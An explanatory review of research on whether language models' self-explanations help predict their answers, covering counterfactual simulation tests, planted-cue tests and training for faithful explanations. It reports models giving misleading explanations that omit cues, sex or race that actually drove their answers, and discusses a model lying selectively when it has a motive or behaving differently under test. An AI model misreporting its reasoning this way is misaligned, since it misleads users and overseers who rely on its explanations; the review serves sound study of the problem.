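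Some of the gain came from reducing the predictors' tendency to expect the answer to change when it didn't. Without explanations, they predicted a change in 17% to 39% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, compared with 12% to 20% with explanations. Telling the predictors that small changes to the input often don't affect the answer might have produced the same improvement, so a baseline that includes this advice would be useful.

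The accuracy of the two most capable predictors rose by about 5 points, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three. Their gains were still smaller after normalising, at roughly 24% compared with 34%. The same pattern appeared with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1, so today's stronger models might gain even less, although they might also extract more from each explanation.

No predictor could have reached 100%, because models sometimes answer the same question differently. Mayne and colleagues ran two models repeatedly and calculated the score of a hypothetical predictor that always chose each model's most common answer. Its normalised gain would have been 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The real explanations achieved 46% and 38% of these maximums, respectively, and randomness accounts for less than half of each model's shortfall from 100%.

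All five predictors were wrong in about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. The paper calls the explanations in these cases "highly misleading", but its definition doesn't require that any predictor would have been right without them. Some of the cases may just have been hard, with explanations that didn't help.

One explanation was clearly misleading. A self-driving car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so the men died both times. The stated principle implied that the car should continue in the second case too, and the explanation didn't say that sex had made a difference. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

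In the income data, changes in education or occupation made misleading explanations more likely, while changes in race, sex or age made almost no difference. Mayne and colleagues infer that explanations mostly mislead because models struggle to describe how they use complicated factors, not because they hide bias. But they also found a case where Claude Sonnet 4.5 left race and marital status out of its explanation, then changed its answer when those two facts changed.

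### How much only the model could have told us

An explanation could help a predictor because it describes the model, or because it contains good ideas about heart disease that most models share. To separate these, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. Self-explanations produced a higher normalised gain in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. In the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with a model's own explanations and 31.7% with other families' explanations.

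The replacement explanations still provided 88% to 95% of the benefit. Any capable model that agrees with the answer can provide most of what helps a predictor, but the rest can matter in individual cases. For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 stressed her short time at the company, while Sonnet also cited her low pay, junior position, age and education. When the researchers changed her record to show longer service and more education, the two models gave different answers. All five predictors were right with the model's own explanation and wrong with the other model's.

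Mayne and colleagues interpret the advantage as evidence of "privileged access" to self-knowledge. Part of it could come from a model rereading its own reasoning, but the Gemma models, which don't reason before answering, had a small advantage too. Another possibility is that the answer and the explanation reflect the same assumptions about employees because the same network produces both. The explanation would then help a predictor even if the model observed nothing about itself.

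In June 2026, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* compared self-explanations with feature attributions. Three small models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to a second question about the same passage. An attribution method removed parts of the passage to find which ones affected the first answer, and a template turned the result into text such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The table gives the percentage-point gain in exactly correct predictions.

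| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential sentence and words | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Reason written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attribution reworded by GPT-4o mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential words | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

A plain template that quoted a whole sentence was far more useful for predicting the model than a fluent rewording, and single words did not help. A reason the model gave after its answer was less useful than the quoted sentence. The format of an explanation can therefore matter more than whether the model wrote it.

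The large gains from chains of thought should be read with some caution, because two questions about the same passage often overlap. In one example, the second question asks when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the chain of thought from the first question includes the remark that the passage never mentions this office. GPT-5 mini correctly predicts that the model won't give an answer, but the chain of thought it read practically contained that answer. Llama's chains of thought also raised accuracy by 18.2 points on average when GPT-5 mini used them to predict the other two models, about three quarters of the gain for predicting Llama itself. The paper concludes that they mainly carry information about the task.

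This may also account for a disagreement between the studies. The earlier StrategyQA tests found no clear advantage for chains of thought, and Mayne and colleagues found that the Qwen models' final explanations beat their chains of thought, which were over five times as long. A long chain of thought about a passage probably often happens to cover the next question, whereas one about a patient tells the predictor less about another patient, and the predictor has to search through 700 words for the factors that matter.

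### Planted cues

The best-known evidence against self-explanations comes from a different kind of test. Researchers add a cue to a question, such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D", and see whether the model switches to D. If it does, they check whether its explanation mentions the professor. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that explanations may omit such cues. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes their result as showing that models can use a chain of thought to rationalise an answer that came from a superficial cue. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues, used the same approach.

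Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that models trained to reason at length admitted the influence of such cues much more reliably than ordinary models did. They note that this is only one aspect of faithfulness. Admission rates also vary with the cue, so a model's score could be excellent or terrible depending on which hints the researcher tried. In an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, cited in *Lie to Me* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

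A model can fail a cue test and still give explanations that help people predict it. Suppose a language model handles loan applications and usually rejects people with several late payments. A researcher adds a note saying that a senior manager wants to reject one applicant. The model rejects her and cites her two late payments as the reason, although it would have approved her without the note. This explanation is false, and a reader who believes it will wrongly predict that the model would still reject her without the note.

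Suppose that 5 of 100 altered applications add or remove such a note, and the other 95 change ordinary facts. Without explanations, the reader correctly predicts 4 of the 5 and 66 of the 95, or 70 in total. With explanations about late payments, she gets all 5 wrong but 80 of the 95 right. Her accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, a normalised gain of one third, even though the model's explanations were false about the note every time. If the test contained no notes, as in a set of ordinary records, her score would not reveal the problem.

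Mayne and colleagues point out that a cue test is a kind of counterfactual test with only one changed input per question. The two approaches are therefore compatible. A cue test checks for one particular omission, while an average over ordinary records estimates how useful the explanations are in normal work.

Each test also misses things the other can find. Cue tests have little to detect once models ignore the cues, and they don't show whether the rest of the explanation is accurate or useful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) also disputes the scoring, arguing that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint and that searching for words about the hint can mislead. This is a fair warning about automatic scoring, but a loan applicant would still want to know about the manager's note, and an explanation that omits it won't help her predict what would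 happen without the note.

### Where the averages can mislead

The inputs researchers choose can change the result as much as the explanations do. For Qwen 3 32B, the normalised gain fell steadily as the records in each pair differed in more features. Mayne and colleagues also tested questions about social stereotypes, using a language model to alter them. On these questions, the gain was 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 35% for both in the main test. The subject may matter as well as the method, since the average gain was also low for the driving dilemmas, at 6.0%, but was 42.8% for diabetes.

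One response is that no set of inputs is neutral, so researchers should use the ones their readers will face. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* recommends that users and developers decide which changes they care about. This is sensible for a hospital that wants to know whether explanations help its doctors. But a figure such as "11% to 37%" then describes a particular collection of records, and readers shouldn't treat it as a general measure of a model's honesty.

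Readers may also need to know the model's other beliefs, as in the hummingbird example, and those beliefs can be wrong. If a model explains that "omnivores can use chopsticks", a reader will predict that it will answer yes when asked whether pigs can use them. If the model wrongly believes that pigs aren't omnivores, it will answer no, and its explanation will score lower even though the model followed it. A user relying on the explanation would still have predicted the wrong answer, though. Using test questions close to the original input reduces this problem, but it doesn't stop a predictor from solving the task itself and ignoring the explanation, as some automated simulators seem to do.

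A positive average can hide areas where explanations make predictions worse. On the driving dilemmas, every Gemma 3 model had a negative gain. Gemma 3 12B's was −30.4%, so predictors would have done better without its explanations, yet its overall score of 33.7% was among the higher ones in the study. Reporting each dataset separately would reveal this, but it wouldn't be enough for a safety-critical system, where one misleading explanation could matter more than a thousand helpful ones. Mayne and colleagues accept that their measure can't offer a worst-case guarantee.

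A model's stated confidence might help users decide which explanations to rely on. Explanations raised prediction accuracy by 11.9 points when the model's stated confidence was high, 10.2 when it was medium and 4.5 when it was low. The gap between high and low confidence was larger for Claude Opus 4.5, whose explanations raised accuracy by 16.8, 8.9 and 2.9 points. The smaller models didn't show this pattern consistently, and even Opus's high-confidence explanations could be wrong about a particular case. The models' own answers were no more accurate when their stated confidence was high.

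All of these results come from models with no obvious motive to mislead anyone. A model with such a motive could explain its ordinary decisions accurately, give false explanations only for the few it was concealing, and still have a high average gain. Mayne and colleagues leave open how faithfulness in harmless settings relates to faithfulness when a model has a motive to hide its reasoning.

A model might also explain itself more carefully if it could tell it was being tested. The researchers found only six clear signs that a model had noticed the test in over 145,000 explanations, four of them from Gemini 3 Pro, which recognised the diabetes dataset. That is reassuring about these models on these questions, but the search could only detect suspicions that the models mentioned. To catch selective lying, a researcher would have to test decisions a model has reason to lie about, using changes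 that make the true explanation and the convenient one predict different answers.

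## Training models to give explanations that aid prediction

A developer can train a model to give explanations that score well on a simulation test. This might make the explanations better, but it might also teach the model to raise the score in some other way, such as by giving away the answer. A simulatability gain is a good training target only if a higher score still means that readers have learned more about the model.

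### Early attempts

Hase and colleagues tried this in 2020, in the paper that introduced the leakage-adjusted score. One network answered questions and explained its answers, while a second network, the simulator, learned to predict those answers. The reward for each explanation was:

reward = α × P(answer given input and explanation) − (1 − α) × P(answer given explanation alone)

Each P is the probability that the simulator gave to the model's actual answer, and α sets the balance between the two terms. If α is 0.5, an explanation that states the answer might get 0.99 for both probabilities, for a reward of 0. One that gets 0.9 with the input and 0.5 without it would have a reward of 0.2. The reward applied only to explanations, so training did not reward the model for changing its answers.

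The results were weak. With one training method, leakage fell in one case from about 86% of explanations to 75%, but only one of four adjusted gains improved significantly, from −15.8 to −10.1 percentage points. Because that gain was still negative, the explanations still made prediction worse by this measure. The other method, reinforcement learning, has a model try different responses and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. This training was unstable, and one adjusted gain fell from −1.3 to −9.2 points.

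*Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2024) used training examples instead of a reward. If a model explains that sparrows can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. The researchers had GPT-4 write follow-up questions like this one and had Claude 2 answer them in line with the first explanation. They then trained a Llama 2 model on the results. Precision, measured as in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, rose from 66.7% to 73.3% on the four datasets used in training and from 76.1% to 79.4% on seven others.

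This kind of training can teach a model to repeat its mistakes. In the paper's example, the consistent answer is that penguins can fly. Llama 2's accuracy still rose by 2 to 3 points on average, perhaps because it picked up knowledge from GPT-4 and Claude 2. When Llama 2 wrote its own training data for one dataset, its explanations became more consistent but its accuracy fell by 5.4%.

### Counterfactual Simulation Training

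Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained much larger models, with up to 235 billion parameters. Their method rewards a chain of thought if it helps a simulator predict the model's answer to a changed question. It has five steps:

1. Make pairs of inputs. In one version, the original question contains a planted cue, such as a professor's opinion, and the changed question is the same but without the cue. In the other, a language model writes a related question, for example by asking about the least of something instead of the most. The researchers kept related questions on which the simulator and the model disagreed about the right answer, so that the simulator would need the model's reasoning.
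2. Run the model on both questions. It writes one chain of thought for each question with a cue, or 16 for each question in the more general version.
3. Score the reasoning. The simulator, another language model, reads the original question, the reasoning and the answer, then predicts the answer to the changed question. It also makes a prediction without the reasoning. Cases where the reasoning corrected or spoiled the prediction count for more in training.
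4. Rewrite failures. An untrained copy of the model gets up to 10 attempts to rewrite misleading reasoning so that the simulator predicts correctly. It must keep the original answer.
5. Train on good and bad examples. Training makes the model more likely to write the successful reasoning and less likely to write the failures. The process then repeats, for up to six rounds.

The method rewards a model when its explanation discloses that a cue influenced it, but doesn't penalise it for following the cue. In the loan example, where the language model rejected an applicant whose file contained a senior manager's note, the simulator has to predict what the model would have done without the note.

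| Did the note change the decision? | Does the reasoning credit the note? | Simulator's prediction without the note | Is the prediction right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Approve | Yes |
| Yes | No | Reject | No |
| No | Yes | Approve | No |
| No | No | Reject | Yes |

A model that follows the note gets the same score, if its explanation mentions this, as a model that ignores the note and doesn't mention it. The bank may also want the model to stop following such notes, but that would require a different reward. Hase and Potts also included many of the model's own answers to the changed questions in the training data to keep those answers stable.

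One example is a question about how the Sun's pull on Mars would change if the Sun were twice as massive. A planted comment marks "four times as much" as correct. Before training, the model wrote only that this was the correct answer. After training, it worked out that the pull would double and wrote that the comment "seems wrong physically", but still gave the answer marked in the comment. The simulator could now predict that the model would answer "twice as much" if the comment were removed.

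### Large gains on cues, small gains elsewhere

The headline results are gains of about 35 points on planted cues and 2 points on general changes, but the two figures use different measures. The 2 points are ordinary simulation accuracy. For cues, Hase and Potts used:

G-mean = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers correctly cleared)

If a cue changes only 10 of 100 answers, a simulator that always predicts no change is right 90% of the time, but its G-mean is 0. A model also can't get a high G-mean by always saying that the cue changed its answer, because the simulator would then be wrong about every answer the cue didn't change.

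For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the G-mean rose by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On one of them, the simulator detected 87% of influenced answers, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. The G-mean also rose on kinds of cue the model had not seen in training. A smaller model trained on one set of exam questions improved by 28 to 47 points on three other datasets. With another large model, training raised the G-mean by about 36 points, while describing the simulation test in the prompt raised it by about 11.

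Rewriting was about five times as efficient as reinforcement learning alone. With rewriting, the G-mean reached 78% after two hours, while reinforcement learning took more than ten. Rewriting also did better on unfamiliar cues, at 81% compared with about 67%. Reinforcement learning lengthened the average chain of thought from 137 words to 187, while rewriting left the length almost unchanged. Rewriting succeeded nearly every time on cues but only about 70% to 80% of the time on general changes, so the general version also needed 16 attempts per question.

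The 2-point gain on general changes is small, and only part of it came from more helpful reasoning. On two of the four datasets, the simulator's accuracy without the reasoning rose too, so the model's answers had become easier to predict but its reasoning had not become more helpful. On the other two, the advantage of reading the reasoning grew from 1.5 points to 2.4 and from 1.5 to 3.0. Accuracy fell slightly on a fifth dataset, which contained mostly factual questions. Mayne and colleagues found larger gains from self-explanations without special training, though on very different questions.

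The difference probably arises mainly because the model's input includes a planted cue but not the change a researcher will make to a question. One sentence about the professor gives the simulator nearly everything it needs. A question about camping could change in hundreds of ways, and the input doesn't show which of the model's beliefs will matter. Hase and Potts tested this idea by moving the cue from the original question to the changed one. With the cue no longer in its input, the model could discuss the wrong one, and its reasoning didn't help if it discussed the answer key when the changed question mentioned a professor.

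Training worked surprisingly poorly for cues that argue against an answer. Hase and Potts trained a model on four such cues, including a comment that marked an option as incorrect. The model learned the training examples perfectly, but its G-mean on new questions with the same cues rose only from 53% to 57%. With cues that argued for an answer, the same model's G-mean rose from 34% to 72%. Every question had two options, so ruling out one should be equivalent to endorsing the other. Hase and Potts suggest that language models handle negation badly. Whatever the cause, the model had not learned a general ability to report what influences it.

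*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) found similar limits without using a simulator. The researchers inserted a word or a user's opinion into a question, and rewarded two small models for mentioning the insertion if and only if it changed the answer. The correlation between whether an insertion influenced the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it rose from near zero to as much as 0.66. But a model trained on random words reached only 0.18 on user opinions, and transfer in the other direction was weaker. The researchers also trained models to say yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models got much better at this, but their explanations still failed to mention the insertion. A model can therefore have usable information about its own behaviour that it leaves out of its explanations.

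### Pleasing the simulator and leaking the answer

An explanation that helps the simulator used in training may not help anyone else. In the 2020 study, people were better than T5 at predicting people's answers but worse at predicting models' answers, with an average difference of about 13 points. Hase and colleagues warned that training an explainer and a simulator together could widen this gap, since the two might develop shared conventions that people can't follow.

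Hase and Potts reduced this risk by using simulators that didn't learn during training. Rewriting worked well with two language models as simulators, though reinforcement learning alone was very weak in most of the setups they tried. The trained reasoning in their examples is plain English that a person could use. Training with one simulator and testing with another, and then with people, would be a better check.

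In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model to describe how it handled a type of request, such as one that encourages discrimination. During training, Llama judged whether the descriptions matched its responses. In testing, a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, predicted whether Llama would refuse each of 400 borderline requests. Training raised the normalised gain from Llama's descriptions from −0.09 to 0.81, so the benefit extended beyond the judge used in training.

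But in earlier runs, Llama's descriptions had often collapsed into vague principles such as "be safe". Almost any response is consistent with such a principle, so a judge can accept it even though it doesn't help a simulator predict which requests the model will refuse. Pres and colleagues addressed this by asking for specific conditions and using a jury of judges with different ethical views. The problem they encountered is a good reason to reward correct predictions directly where possible.

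Leakage is harder to define here than in an ordinary simulation test. The simulator already knows the model's original answer, so repeating it in the explanation doesn't help. But reasoning such as "I would answer A, but I will say B because the professor does" reveals what the model would answer without the cue. This is literally leakage, but it's also exactly what a reader wants to know about the cue. The low false-alarm rate is important because it shows that the model didn't say this every time.

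The rewriting step could also leak answers, because the copy that rewrites the reasoning sees the changed question and the model's answer to it, and could include that answer in the training examples. The trained model can't copy answers during the test, because it writes its reasoning before it sees the changed question. But it can still learn to anticipate likely changes. In one example, a parent stops taking a son camping because he can now swim, and the changed version says that he can't swim. After training, the model's reasoning about the original mentioned that people who can't swim can still go camping. This nearly answers the changed question, but it seems to be a more general explanation rather than a leak.

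### When the behaviour changes instead

Training can also raise the score by making the model behave as its explanation implies. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a model is asked whether *Age of Ultron* came out after *The Winter Soldier*. Both before and after training, its explanation gives the films' release dates. But consistency rises from 0.06 to 0.95 because the model's answers to related questions change to fit those dates.

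Hase and Potts checked for such changes. After training on cues, the simulator that saw only the original answer did no better, so the gain there came from the reasoning. Task accuracy usually fell by only 1 or 2 points. They also monitored how often cues changed the model's answers, because their reward could accidentally affect this. Reasoning corrects the simulator's prediction mostly when a cue has changed the answer, so giving these cases extra weight also trains the model to follow cues. They chose a weight that kept the influence of cues roughly constant in large models, and warn that a higher weight can increase that influence.

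Training may change how the model reaches its answers even if the answers stay the same. In the question about Mars, the trained model writes out the physics before deferring to the comment. The untrained model didn't write out this working. The new reasoning may accurately describe how the trained model decides without describing how the untrained model decided.

Cheah and colleagues had less control over this problem. They recorded which insertions changed each model's answers only once, before training, and kept using those labels as the model changed. They acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from answers drifting towards the old labels, but they didn't measure how much.

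Whether a change in behaviour is a fault or a benefit depends on what the training is for. If the aim is to find out how an existing model works, the change is a fault, because training has altered the model that the explanation was supposed to describe. If the aim is a model that people can predict and control, the change can be a benefit, but only if the stated rule is a good one. For example, a bank might welcome the change if its model's explanation stated that postcodes were ignored and training made this true. It would be less likely to welcome a change that made the model follow a stated rule of rejecting every applicant, even though the model would then be perfectly predictable.

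Pres and colleagues separated the two possibilities by training either the descriptions or the behaviour. Training the behaviour to fit the descriptions cut the success rate of attacks meant to get harmful responses from 15% to 0.5%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 10%. The normalised simulatability gain was −0.29, so the descriptions did not help Gemini predict the model. Training both at once gave a gain of 0.66 and an attack success rate of 3.5%. Pres and colleagues also warn that this training may discourage strategies that work well but are hard to put into words.

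### Checking explanations without training the model

Another option is to leave the model unchanged and check each explanation before anyone reads it. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, did this for models that play Crafter, a survival game. A language model drafts an explanation of a player's move, splits it into claims and tests the doubtful ones by editing the game. For example, to test the claim that the player made a pickaxe to gather iron, it can remove the iron and check whether the player still makes a pickaxe. It then deletes or rewrites the claims that fail.

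A second language model used each explanation to predict what the player would do in edited games. Its predictions were right 46% of the time with checked explanations, compared with 20% for the best alternative. When the first model only reflected on its draft without testing it, accuracy was 18%, so the improvement seems to have come from the tests.

But the test questions for each explanation were generated from that explanation, and Kim and colleagues point out that an explanation that covers only a few simple behaviours could get easier questions. The checker also edits the game in the same way as the final test, so an explanation that reports the result of one edit may do well when the test makes a similar edit. A fixed set of edited games, chosen before the explanations are written, would show whether the checked explanations also help with edits the checker never tried.
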